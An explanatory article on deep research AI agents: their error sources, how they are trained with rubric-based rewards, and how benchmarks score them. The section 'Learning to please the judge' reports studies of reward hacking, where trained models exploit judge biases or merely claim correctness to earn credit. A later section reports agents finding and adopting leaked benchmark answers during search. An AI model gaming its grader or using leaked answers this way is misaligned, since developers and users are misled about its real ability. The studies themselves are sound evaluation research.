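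*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) offers some evidence on where these mistakes enter, by checking each agent's output against what that agent received. Most agents made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. In the two systems with stronger models, most mistakes by the agents below the lead agent were hallucinations, meaning content their inputs didn't support, while the lead agent mostly made citation errors. A third system, built on a smaller model, hallucinated at every stage. Fixes based on this diagnosis raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and citation precision by 3 to 7, with no loss of quality.

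These results favour extracting facts early, one page at a time, because that resembles the task agents did well. But a summary that is faithful overall can still leave out a qualifier such as "cars only".

### What happens when only the writer changes

Wu also built an audit, ClaimProbe, which splits a finished report into claims and compares them with the evidence that the system retrieved. Take the sentence "Traffic fell 18% in London and 20% in Stockholm, so Stockholm's charge worked better." A split into claims gives one about London, one about Stockholm and one comparing the two, so the correct Stockholm figure can't make up for the other two claims. ClaimProbe measures four things, which would apply to the congestion report roughly as follows:

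| Measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The report gives a 12% fall for New York, which no retrieved page contains |
| Misattribution | The 20% fall in Stockholm has a link to the city report |
| Citation hygiene | A figure has no citation, or a broken one |
| Necessary-fact recall | The report omits the year when Stockholm's charge was off |

The audit tests whether claims match the evidence, not whether they are true. If the newspaper got New York's figure wrong and the report repeats it, the claim still counts as grounded. Necessary-fact recall also depends on which facts someone decides a good report needs, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

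Using ClaimProbe, Wu found that strong deep research systems can leave out key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stay stable. In the congestion report, for example, 18%, 28%, and 18% with the wrong link would all satisfy a criterion such as "states how traffic changed in each city", unless the grader has the correct figure and checks it.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tested this weakness more directly. For each of 750 questions, the researchers copied a generated report and replaced three to five facts in the copy, such as names and dates, with plausible wrong ones. The same AI judge then scored both versions. It failed to score the original higher in 99 pairs (13%) when the rubrics were written from the question alone, and in 46 pairs (6%) when they were tied to specific evidence.

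So judges usually passed this test even with the weaker rubrics. That doesn't necessarily contradict Wu, because a judge passes if it scores the original even slightly higher, and a difference that small could easily disappear among differences in style and coverage when the judge compares reports from two separate systems.

Wu then used ClaimWriter to replace only the report-writing component in three existing deep research frameworks. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality stayed largely the same.

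Since only the writer changed, better searching can't explain the improvement. A 2.6-fold reduction removes about 62% of the hallucination and a 4.5-fold reduction about 78%, so most of the hallucination in these frameworks came from how they wrote and could be avoided with the same research. The ratios don't show how much hallucination remains, since a 4.5-fold reduction could mean a fall from 45% of claims to 10%, or from 9% to 2%.

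Recall can't exceed 100%, so a framework whose recall rose by a factor of 1.7 must have started at about 59% or lower, and even one whose recall rose by a factor of 1.2 must have started at 83% or lower. The original writers therefore left out at least a sixth of the necessary facts in every framework, and at least two fifths in the worst one.

The comparison warrants a little caution because the test favors ClaimWriter's design. ClaimWriter builds reports from source-linked claims, and ClaimProbe scores reports by checking claims against sources. An audit by another group, or a panel of readers checking the reports by hand, would be more convincing.

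*EviReport* (2026) gives some independent support. Its system also extracts verifiable facts and writes only from them. On eight topics, it covered 2.16 times as many facts as strong baselines and was 8.9 points more accurate. However, some of this gain probably comes from better research, because the system runs extra searches when it finds gaps. Its creators also built the benchmark.

Linking claims to sources also makes a report easier to update. If the transport agency corrects London's figure from 18% to 16%, a system with a table of facts can find the claims that depend on that row and redraft only those passages. Wu found that ClaimWriter carried changed facts into the revised report more often than any other update method tested, and at lower cost. Other designs have more trouble with revision, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found deep research agents unreliable at revising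 their own reports over several turns.

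## How are the underlying models trained to do research?

The search loop, subagents and separate writing stages are software around a language model, which still chooses each search and writes each sentence. How well it does this depends on its training. For example, GPT-5-mini stopped too early far more often than MiroThinker in the same software.

### Learning from a score

Developers start with a model trained on a large amount of text. Many then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good research. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the result, not examples to imitate. The model attempts the same task several times, and software gives each attempt a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. This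 repeats over thousands of tasks.

A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others on the same task. An attempt with reward R gets the advantage A = (R − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

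The reward covers the whole attempt. If an agent thinks of the clever search for traffic levels during Stockholm's off year but then misreads the page and gets a low score, training makes that search a little less likely. Over many attempts this should even out, because clever searches lead to good results more often than bad ones. But if every attempt in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

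### What OpenAI has disclosed

At launch, OpenAI said it had trained deep research "end-to-end" on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, its first reasoning model. End-to-end training covers the whole job, from the first search to the answer. The model learned to plan its research, react to what it found, and decide when to backtrack without hand-written rules.

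Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained the reason for this about three weeks after the launch in a Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Developers usually build an agent as a fixed graph of steps and let a language model make the decisions at some of them. Tobin said this approach quickly produces a prototype, but it soon fails in real use because the designer can't foresee every situation and the model never trained on those decisions. He called "you get what you optimize for" probably the number one lesson of machine learning.

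The interview and OpenAI's system card together give a fair outline of the training, with large gaps.

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New browsing datasets, from questions with known answers to open-ended tasks with rubrics | How many of each |
| Grading | A reasoning model compared each response with the known answer or the rubric | How often it graded wrongly |
| Rubrics | OpenAI used them | Who wrote them, and how it weighted the criteria |
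| Citations | The team tried to make sure they were correct during training | Whether they earned a reward of their own |
| Model | A fine-tuned version of o3 | Whether later versions had the same training |

OpenAI probably still trains its research models in a similar way, since it credited the method for the first version's success. Short-answer tasks may well have made up most of the training, but this is a guess based on Fulford and Tobin talking mainly about hard browsing tasks.

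### Why short answers came first

According to *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), most open research agents, meaning those whose makers publish their models, were trained on questions with short answers. Such answers are easy to grade and take little compute to check. If the question is which year Stockholm made its congestion charge permanent, the reward is 1 when the answer matches the key and 0 when it doesn't. A model can't earn the reward by making a wrong answer sound persuasive.

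A research report has no single correct version to grade it against. One good report on congestion charges might have a section for each city, while another compares the cities measure by measure, and the two might not share a sentence. Experts could grade the reports, but training takes far too many attempts for that (one DR Tulu run needed 486,400).

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUEST* that a right-or-wrong reward also provides little information about which of a model's choices helped, because research tasks usually involve several criteria at once.

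### Scoring a report with a rubric

Rubric rewards replace the answer key with a rubric for each question. An AI judge gives each criterion a verdict J, which in DR Tulu is 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is

S = (w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₖJₖ) / (sum of the positive weights)

where each w is a criterion's weight. A negative weight marks something the report should avoid. Suppose the model writes four reports on the congestion request:

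| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States how traffic changed in all three cities | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions that London's figure counts only cars | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions that traffic rose while Stockholm's charge was off | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ranks the cities by their raw percentages | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
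| **Advantage** | | +1.39 | −1.39 | −0.28 | +0.28 |

Report A earns 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points out of a possible 7. Report B earns 3 and loses 2. Without the penalty, B and C would tie, and training would not discourage the unsound ranking. The first criterion has the highest weight but doesn't affect training here, because all four reports satisfy it.

Developers differ in how they handle penalties. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), for example, weights criteria at 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity and doesn't let penalties push the total below zero.

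### DR Tulu: rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained a small model with 8 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning begins, the system runs a web search on each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write some criteria that remain in use throughout training.

After each round of training, GPT-4.1 reads all the attempts at a question, including what they retrieved, and adds more criteria. If one attempt found the city report on Stockholm's off year, GPT-4.1 could add the third criterion in the table above. It can also add penalties for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. Software removes any added criterion on which every attempt scored the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

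The model was first trained to imitate about 16,000 trajectories, most of them by GPT-5. It was then trained with rewards on about 9,000 open-ended questions, with at most ten tool calls per attempt and GPT-4.1-mini as judge. Smaller rewards covered format, searching and citations. The final run took 27,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour).

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four report benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's 2025 product. The lead comes entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, which tests reviews of scientific literature and also scores citations. DR Tulu scored 88.3 on it and OpenAI's product 79.6, but OpenAI's product scored higher on the other three benchmarks. DR Tulu is much cheaper, at about $0.002 per question on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's product.

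The changing rubrics account for only a small part of the gain. Without them, the average was at most 2 points lower, though the gap grew as training continued.

### DeepRubric: evidence first, question second

A rubric written from a research request alone can miss points its writer didn't know to ask about. *DEEPRUBRIC* builds the rubric before the request. A model starts from a topic, splits it into smaller questions and retrieves documents for each, up to three levels deep. For congestion charges, one branch might go from Stockholm to its trial to traffic during the year the charge was off. The smallest questions become the criteria, and the model then writes a research request that covers them. GPT-5.1 checks the result.

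This produced 9,064 requests with an average of seven criteria each. About 58% of the criteria are factual, and the rest test reasoning or comparison, such as whether the report explains why London's and Stockholm's figures measure different things. The total reward is

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

The researchers started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as DR Tulu. They trained it to imitate trajectories on only 200 requests, then used reinforcement learning on the rest, during which it searched a local copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers instead of the web. After 750 GPU-hours, it averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for a DR Tulu run that took 9,700 GPU-hours.

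That DR Tulu run wasn't the final one. Shao and colleagues' scores for their 27,000-hour version average 69.8 on the same three benchmarks. DeepRubric reached 69.4 with twice as much training data, so it seems to come close in a small fraction of the computing time.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the tree. With the same requests and a shorter training run, rubrics from the tree led to an average of 67.1, against 64.8 for rubrics written from the request alone. Without GPT-5.1's revisions, which changed more than nine in ten of the rubrics, the tree's average was 65.6. The tree by itself therefore accounts for 0.8 points of the 2.3-point lead, and the revisions account for the other 1.5.

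### QUEST: synthetic tasks of both kinds

Xie and colleagues at Ohio State University and Amazon wanted one model that could both find obscure facts and write reports. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to create about 8,000 tasks from popular search topics, each with a tree-structured rubric.

For tasks with checkable answers, GPT-5 writes a program that tests each condition separately, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. For reports, the criteria fall under four headings, which are instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. The judge scores the model's report alongside a reference report, and the result is

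score = J(report) / (J(report) + J(reference))

A score of 0.5 means that the report is as good as the reference, and the report gets the full reward of 1. Slightly weaker reports get 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Two earlier designs failed because their rewards varied too little to guide training well. When the judge scored each report on its own, about half got nearly full marks. When it only picked a winner, the early model lost almost every time, so almost every reward was zero.

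The total reward is R = 0.75s + 0.25fs, where s is the rubric reward and f is the share of checked citations that support their claims. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.8, R is 0.475. Because f is multiplied by s, a report with a rubric reward of zero gets no reward for its citations, even if they are all accurate.

The model was trained in three stages. It first learned to extract relevant text from web pages and to summarise its own history, separating facts it had checked from doubtful ones. It then learned to imitate about 24,000 successful trajectories. Finally, reinforcement learning on only 1,133 tasks substantially improved its reports but slightly lowered its scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests that need more general reasoning.

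The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 47.0 for OpenAI's 2025 product. On BrowseComp, it answered 45.5% of questions correctly with its own summaries and 64.6% with a different way of clearing its context window. OpenAI's product answered 51.5% correctly.

### Learning to please the judge

Tobin's lesson applies to rubrics too. A model that trains on a rubric learns to satisfy the rubric and the judge, and the reports may or may not get better. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses it as

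J = r + B + ε

where J is the judge's score, r is the true quality, B is the judge's biases and ε is noise. A bias might be a preference for long answers. The model can raise its score through r or through B, and reward hacking means that it increasingly does so through B.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that even a crude trick worked, with judges giving high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. At one point in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of questions, so their scores could no longer be used to rank them.

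In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated judging errors from gaps in the rubrics. They trained small models on medical and science questions, then had three stronger models grade the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly earned credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. A typical mistake was to give credit for a criterion that was only partly met, much like passing a report that gives figures for London and Stockholm when New York is also required. A better training judge kept the share between 15% and 21%.

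Using stronger models as judges did not fix the rubrics' flaws. On the medical questions, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what rubrics reward. In their data, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something and 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that a congestion report should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

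These experiments didn't use human graders for the overall comparison or involve web research, so the size of the problem in deep research products is uncertain. But Shao and colleagues also noticed that a higher training reward didn't always mean higher benchmark scores.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Vary the rubric.** Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick pays off every time. On ResearchQA, a stronger judge's scores for the standard model fell 21.5 points from their peak. With half the criteria dropped, they still fell 16.4, so this only slows the decline.
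- **Repair the rubric before training.** *RubricArmor* (2026) takes this approach, and DeepRubric's evidence trees serve a similar purpose. Its rubrics were better at catching planted factual errors, but an error that nobody anticipated can still go unpunished.
- **Stop in time.** Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model's own probabilities that peaked within 100 training steps of its best performance, without any need for a stronger judge.

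A more ambitious approach is to train the judge along with the writer. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to do both jobs. When evaluating, the model chooses the criteria and their weights, gathers evidence and scores eight reports, and it learns to write better reports from those scores. Every five steps, GPT-5.2 adjusts the limits on what the evaluator may choose.

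Overall scores on DeepResearch Bench rose by a modest 2.5 to 5 points across four combinations of small models and research software. In three of the four, the score was only about half a point or less above that of a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Readability fell in all four. GPT-5.2 both shaped the training criteria and graded the final reports.

The evaluator also needs a reward, and Zhu and colleagues base it on how much the eight reports' conclusions agree. When they froze the writer and trained only the evaluator, it learned to choose superficial criteria that produced similar reports, and valid citations dropped sharply. The evaluator also gets the full reward if all eight congestion reports conclude that Stockholm's charge worked twice as well as New York's, whether or not that is true.

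## Why is finding facts a different skill from writing a report?

Training on short questions teaches a model to find an answer, but writing a report takes more than that. Yu and colleagues distinguish deep search agents, which look for specific facts, from deep research agents, which combine material from many sources into one consistent report. The main difficulty for deep research agents is combining the material.

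### Five abilities

Suppose the congestion research ends with five sources. The figures are again invented. The last source is new and seems to contradict the newspaper.

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Transport agency's page | Cars entering central London fell 18% over several years |
| Journal article | Vehicles crossing the boundary of Stockholm's zone fell 20% |
| City report | Traffic rose again while Stockholm's charge was off |
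| Newspaper | Vehicles entering New York's zone fell 10% in the first few months |
| Drivers' association | Traffic across all of Manhattan fell 3% in the same months |

A good report on these sources takes five abilities:

- **Locating sources.** The city report is the hardest to find, because the request doesn't mention Stockholm's trial.
- **Extracting facts.** London's 18% has to keep its qualifiers, "cars only" and "over several years".
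- **Reconciling sources.** The newspaper and the drivers' association can both be right, because much of Manhattan lies outside the charging zone.
- **Drawing conclusions.** None of the sources states that Stockholm has the best evidence. That follows from putting the journal article's fall next to the city report's rebound.
- **Saying how sure it is.** Stockholm's result deserves more confidence than New York's, which covers only a few months. London's is somewhere in between, since other things could have reduced car traffic over several years.

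Now suppose two systems have all five sources and write a short report each. The first one writes:

> Cars entering central London fell 18% over several years. In Stockholm, vehicles crossing the zone's boundary fell 20%, and traffic rose again while the charge was off. In New York, a newspaper reports a 10% fall in vehicles entering the zone, while a drivers' association reports a 3% fall across Manhattan.

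The second one writes:

> Traffic fell in all three cities, and Stockholm has the best evidence that the charge was the cause, because traffic rose again when the city stopped charging. The size of the effect is harder to compare because London's 18% counts only cars, Stockholm's 20% counts all vehicles, and New York's 10% is an early figure. A drivers' association reports 3%, but that figure includes streets outside the zone.

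Every statement in the first report is correct, but the official asked for a comparison and would have to work it out alone. If a test asked each system how much traffic fell in Stockholm, both would get full marks.

### Four tests of finding

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, history and geography. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote the questions to be hard to answer but easy to check. The question writers also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's deep research couldn't solve them. The score is the share of correct answers.

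Agents now answer about nine in ten of the test's questions correctly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. Teams of agents do slightly better. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard for the test, lists 92.2% for four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 93.3% for a team of Claude Mythos 5 agents. It also lists 84.0% for AREX-2, an open model with only 27 billion parameters.

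The software around the model also affects the score. On the same leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% when the software deleted the old history and 69.0% when the software condensed it.

GAIA tests everyday assistant tasks, some involving spreadsheets, images or audio. Its 466 questions come in three levels, from at most five steps up to long sequences with many tools (*AIOS*, 2024). Each question has one correct answer, which is a few words, a number or a short list. A program checks responses for a near-exact match with that answer (*GAIA*, 2023).

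GAIA is the hardest of the four to give a current score for. Yu and colleagues measured 63.1% for MiroThinker-30B and 56.3% for GPT-5-mini on 103 text-only questions, but neither is a leading model. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra include BrowseComp but not GAIA.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Its writers wanted them to be difficult for specialists and hard to look up, so it was never mainly a search test. Developers now often run it with search tools, which can raise scores a lot. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% without the web and 38.6% with it. In OpenAI's September table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. Claude Opus 5 is 6.4 points ahead of Astra here, though it was slightly behind on BrowseComp.

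*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the research a report needs. Many of its 900 prompts, which cover 17 fields, ask for a complete list. One prompt asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. To answer it, an agent has to collect candidates from several places, remove duplicates and decide when the list is complete.

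The main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of submitted items that are right) with recall R (the share of right items submitted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gupta and colleagues also report the share of answers that are "fully correct", with nothing missing and nothing extra. Suppose a prompt asks for every city with a congestion charge and the key has ten names:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fully correct? |
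|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 names, all right | 100% | 80% | 0.89 | No |
| 12 names, 9 right | 75% | 90% | 0.82 | No |
| 14 names, 10 right | 71% | 100% | 0.83 | No |
| 10 names, all right | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | Yes |

The share of fully correct answers and the F1 score can rank systems differently. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had more fully correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro (59.4% against 56.6%) but a lower F1 (73.2 against 76.9), because it more often got nothing right.

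### Where the scores stand

Haas and Basu Mallick published three scores for Google's agent in December 2025, which make a useful baseline.

| Test | Google's agent, December 2025 | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 59.2% | 93.3% (team of Claude Mythos 5 agents, June 2026) |
| DeepSearchQA | 66.1% | 93.3% (Deep Research Max, April 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search | 46.4% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |

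The two 93.3% figures match by coincidence. Google published the DeepSearchQA figure when it launched Deep Research Max, along with 85.9% on BrowseComp. The December figure of 66.1% was the fully correct rate, and the same system's F1 score was 81.9%. The agent improved by 27 points in four months if 93.3% is a fully correct rate, or by 11 if it is an F1 score.

Deep Research Max's 85.9% on BrowseComp matches the score that Steel.dev lists for Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, before Google built Deep Research Max on that model. Either the research agent doesn't improve the model's BrowseComp score, or both numbers come from the same run.

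Google's launch chart also compared the agent with rival models, and The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* criticises this comparison. The chart included GPT-5.4, although OpenAI's own research product was running on GPT-5.2 at the time, and it left out OpenAI's best search model, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI reported a BrowseComp score of up to 89.3% for that model, above Google's 85.9%. Anthropic had also published a higher score for Claude Opus 4.6 than the chart showed. Running a model through its plain developer interface instead of its maker's own search software could explain gaps like these.

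The benefit of repeated attempts also needs careful reading. Gupta and colleagues report that Google's agent got 67.2% of questions fully correct with one attempt and 85.7% with eight. Haas and Basu Mallick label these scores pass@1 and pass@8. Pass@8 normally counts a question as solved if any of the eight attempts is right, but a customer with eight different lists wouldn't know which one to use.

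### Hard to find, easy to check

Short-answer questions are popular because finding the answer takes far more work than checking it. A question writer can start from an obscure fact and work backwards to a question. For the congestion example, the writer might pick the city report and ask for the title of a document about a toll that a northern European capital switched off for a year, adding a few clues about the people who wrote it. An agent may have to read a hundred pages to find that title, but checking its answer takes a second.

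No answer key like that exists for a sentence such as "Stockholm has the best evidence". A marker has to read the sources and decide whether they support the claim. Two competent markers might disagree, particularly about how confident the sentence should sound.

Making short-answer questions fair also removes much of what makes a report difficult. Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research each question independently and dropped any prompt that turned out to be ambiguous. Many of their prompts also name the source to use, such as World Bank data for 2023. This keeps the answer stable, but the agent no longer has to choose between sources that disagree. In the congestion example, the equivalent would be asking for New York's figure "according to the newspaper".

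Expressing doubt earns no credit either. If a question has one right answer, DeepSearchQA fails an agent that offers two candidates or claims no answer exists. That makes sense for a question about who won a World Cup, but for New York's traffic, "10% in the zone, 3% across Manhattan, and too early to be sure" is a better answer than either number alone.

DeepSearchQA does test some synthesis. One of its prompts requires combining two sources to find in which of four years Nvidia's share price grew by more than 125% and the US economy by more than 2.5%. But each condition is either true or false, and the question already contains the reasoning. In the congestion request, the system has to work out for itself that it matters which vehicles a figure includes.

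Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky guess also scores the same as careful research, since only the final answer counts. Wrong answers score the same too, whatever caused them. On a question about freight in EU countries, Google's agent found the right candidates but couldn't find all the tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly. On another question, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet with the data, reported that it couldn't open it and stopped. In a report, the second failure would be much less dangerous, because the reader would know that the figure was missing.

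### Do the two skills go together?

To find out how closely the two skills track each other, researchers would have to run the same systems, with the same settings, on a search test and a report test. Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of task but used different systems for each, so their results can't show whether systems that search well also write good reports.

Xie and colleagues' QUEST models come closer, because the same models were tested on both fact-finding and report writing. As the last section described, reinforcement learning improved their reports while slightly lowering two of their short-answer scores. The largest model nearly matched OpenAI's 2025 product on reports, but on BrowseComp it was 6 points behind or 13 ahead, depending on how it managed its context window. Two systems are too few for a correlation, but neither BrowseComp gap carried over to the report scores.

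Experiments that replace one part of a system are more informative. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gives agents a fixed collection of pages instead of the live web, so researchers can change the search tool and keep the model. With a keyword search, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly. With a search tool that matches meanings as well as words, it answered 70.1% and needed fewer searches, according to the paper's 2026 conference version. The model mattered even more, since the small open model Search-R1 answered only 3.9% correctly with the keyword search.

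By contrast, Chien-Sheng Wu's ClaimWriter experiment reduced hallucination by replacing only the writer. So a better search tool can improve the answers even if the model stays the same, and the report can improve with a better writer and no new research.

Finding facts and writing reports probably improve together across generations of models, because a more capable model tends to be better at most things. A rise from 59% to 91% on BrowseComp is therefore some evidence of better reports, but a lead of one or two points over a rival released the same month is hardly any evidence.

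High search scores don't mean that finding sources is solved, though. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI tested six models with web search on questions about the news and found that the models were weakest at finding the relevant reports. BrowseComp questions also have a definite answer somewhere on the web, which isn't true of every figure a report needs.

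### When the answers are on the web

An agent that can search the web can also find the questions it is being tested on. Developers publish benchmarks on sites that host datasets, students copy exam questions to revision sites, and researchers quote examples in papers. In 2025, Han and colleagues named this problem search-time contamination and detected it by checking whether an agent's search results included Hugging Face, the largest host of such datasets.

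Wang and colleagues found that check too crude, because a page can mention a benchmark without giving away an answer, and answers also appear on many other sites. They separate three kinds of leak:

- In a **metadata leak**, the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or a question bank.
- In a **context leak**, the agent opens a page that has the question's wording, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
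- In an **answer leak**, the page has both the question and the answer.

They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. Software looked for the first two kinds, and a language model judged whether a page gave the answer away. On one set that people had also labelled, the judging model had no false positives but missed about a sixth of the leaks.

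The agent opened a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams, but for about 1% in MedXpertQA, a newer set. Once it had seen an answer, it usually adopted it. On MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, its share of correct answers rose from 8% just before it opened such a page to 90% just after. Part of that jump comes from the scoring, which counts a step with no answer yet as wrong. Online copies of the questions sometimes listed the options in a different order, which briefly misled the agent.

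It is harder to estimate how much leaks raise the final score. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks added up to 4 points on 149 biology, chemistry and medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They seem to have subtracted the agent's score on the 77 questions with no sign of a leak (20.8%) from its score on all 149 (24.8%). But only three of the questions had an answer leak, and these can add at most 2 points. The rest could come from weaker leaks, or the other 72 questions may have been easier. The same subtraction for MedMCQA gives a negative number, which would mean that leaks hurt the agent. The number is probably negative because hard questions lead to longer searches, which find more benchmark pages.

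On MedMCQA, search raised the agent's score from 72.5% to 87.3%. The agent was right about 95% of the time on questions with answer leaks. If it would have answered 72.5% of those correctly without search, the leaks account for roughly 5 of the 15 points that search added.

Commercial products also encounter leaked test answers. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research the first 100 MedQA questions and checked the pages it visited. For 60 of the questions, at least one page contained both the question and its answer. The model scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could hardly have affected its score. They would matter much more on a test that the model can't pass from memory.

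### Blocked sites, private answers and frozen pages

The simplest way to keep an agent from finding a test's answers online is to block the pages that might contain them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists more than 70 blocked addresses for Humanity's Last Exam. They include Hugging Face and several copies of it, homework sites, web archives, a translation service that could display a blocked page, and the *Nature* article about the exam. Another model, Claude Opus 5, then read every transcript and flagged any in which the agent seemed to have found an answer on a page about the exam. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong.

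This is a lot of work for one benchmark, and somebody has to find a leak before they can block it. Marking confirmed cases wrong is also slightly harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions by itself, but it removes the reward for finding the answer key. A score from a developer that takes fewer precautions isn't directly comparable.

The answers to 301 of GAIA's 466 questions are private. Researchers can't mark those questions themselves, so many test their systems on the 165 with public answers, as *SCOPE* (2025) does. Published GAIA scores therefore often come from those 165 questions.

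Testing agents on a fixed collection of web pages is more thorough. In BrowseComp-Plus, every agent searches the same human-checked pages, so nobody can add a leaked answer later and two models can use exactly the same search tool. Wang and colleagues recommend closed collections like this, along with published search histories and questions that stay private or change over time.

A closed collection can still contain leaked answers, though. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources, opened no leaked answers on MedQA. But its leakage rate on PubMedQA was 78%, because that benchmark's questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed, and those articles were among its sources.

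Freezing the pages also changes what the test measures. Deep Research Max and ChatGPT's deep research come with their own search engines, and much of what customers pay for is how well those engines handle the live web, including blocked pages, content farms and last week's news. A frozen collection is good for comparing models, but it can't measure how well a product finds a New York traffic figure published yesterday.

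## How do benchmarks turn a long report into a score?

A report has no answer key, so most benchmarks score it against another report, a list of criteria, or a map of what there is to know about the topic.

An AI judge usually grades the reports, mainly because human grading is slow. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had three experts grade each of 200 reports, which took 225 hours.

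### Comparing with another report

To match the mix of topics that real users ask about, Du and colleagues took 96,147 requests from a chatbot with web search, had a language model pick out the 44,019 that needed proper research, and sorted those into 22 fields. The benchmark's 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, keep roughly the same mix. PhDs and senior practitioners wrote the tasks to be hard, so their difficulty doesn't reflect that of real users' requests.

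The quality score comes from a method called RACE, which has four dimensions:

- **Comprehensiveness** is whether the report covers the important parts of the topic.
- **Insight** is how well it analyses causes, effects and trends.
- **Instruction following** is whether it sticks to the request and answers it.
- **Readability** is whether it has a clear structure and fluent language.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and decides how much each dimension should count. It does this several times, and the software averages the weights. The judge then writes detailed criteria for each dimension. It scores the report on every criterion and, at the same time, scores a reference report on the same task.

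The judge's instructions include sample weights for a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. With those weights and invented marks out of ten, the congestion report might do like this:

| Dimension | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 9 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
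| **Weighted total** | | **7.2** | **8.0** |

The final score is

S = report / (report + reference) = 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0) = 0.474

which the benchmark would publish as 47.4. QUEST's training reward uses the same formula.

A score of 50 therefore means that the report tied with the reference. A report that earned half the reference's marks would score 33, and a perfect ten against this reference would score only 56. Dividing a score by its distance from 100 gives the report's marks as a share of the reference's. In the original tests, Gemini's product scored 48.88, or about 96% of the reference's marks, OpenAI's scored 46.98 (89%), Perplexity's 42.25 (73%), and Grok's Deeper Search 40.24 (67%). These percentages are approximate because the published scores are averages over the tasks. The gap of less than nine points between first and last is equivalent to more than a quarter of the reference's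 marks.

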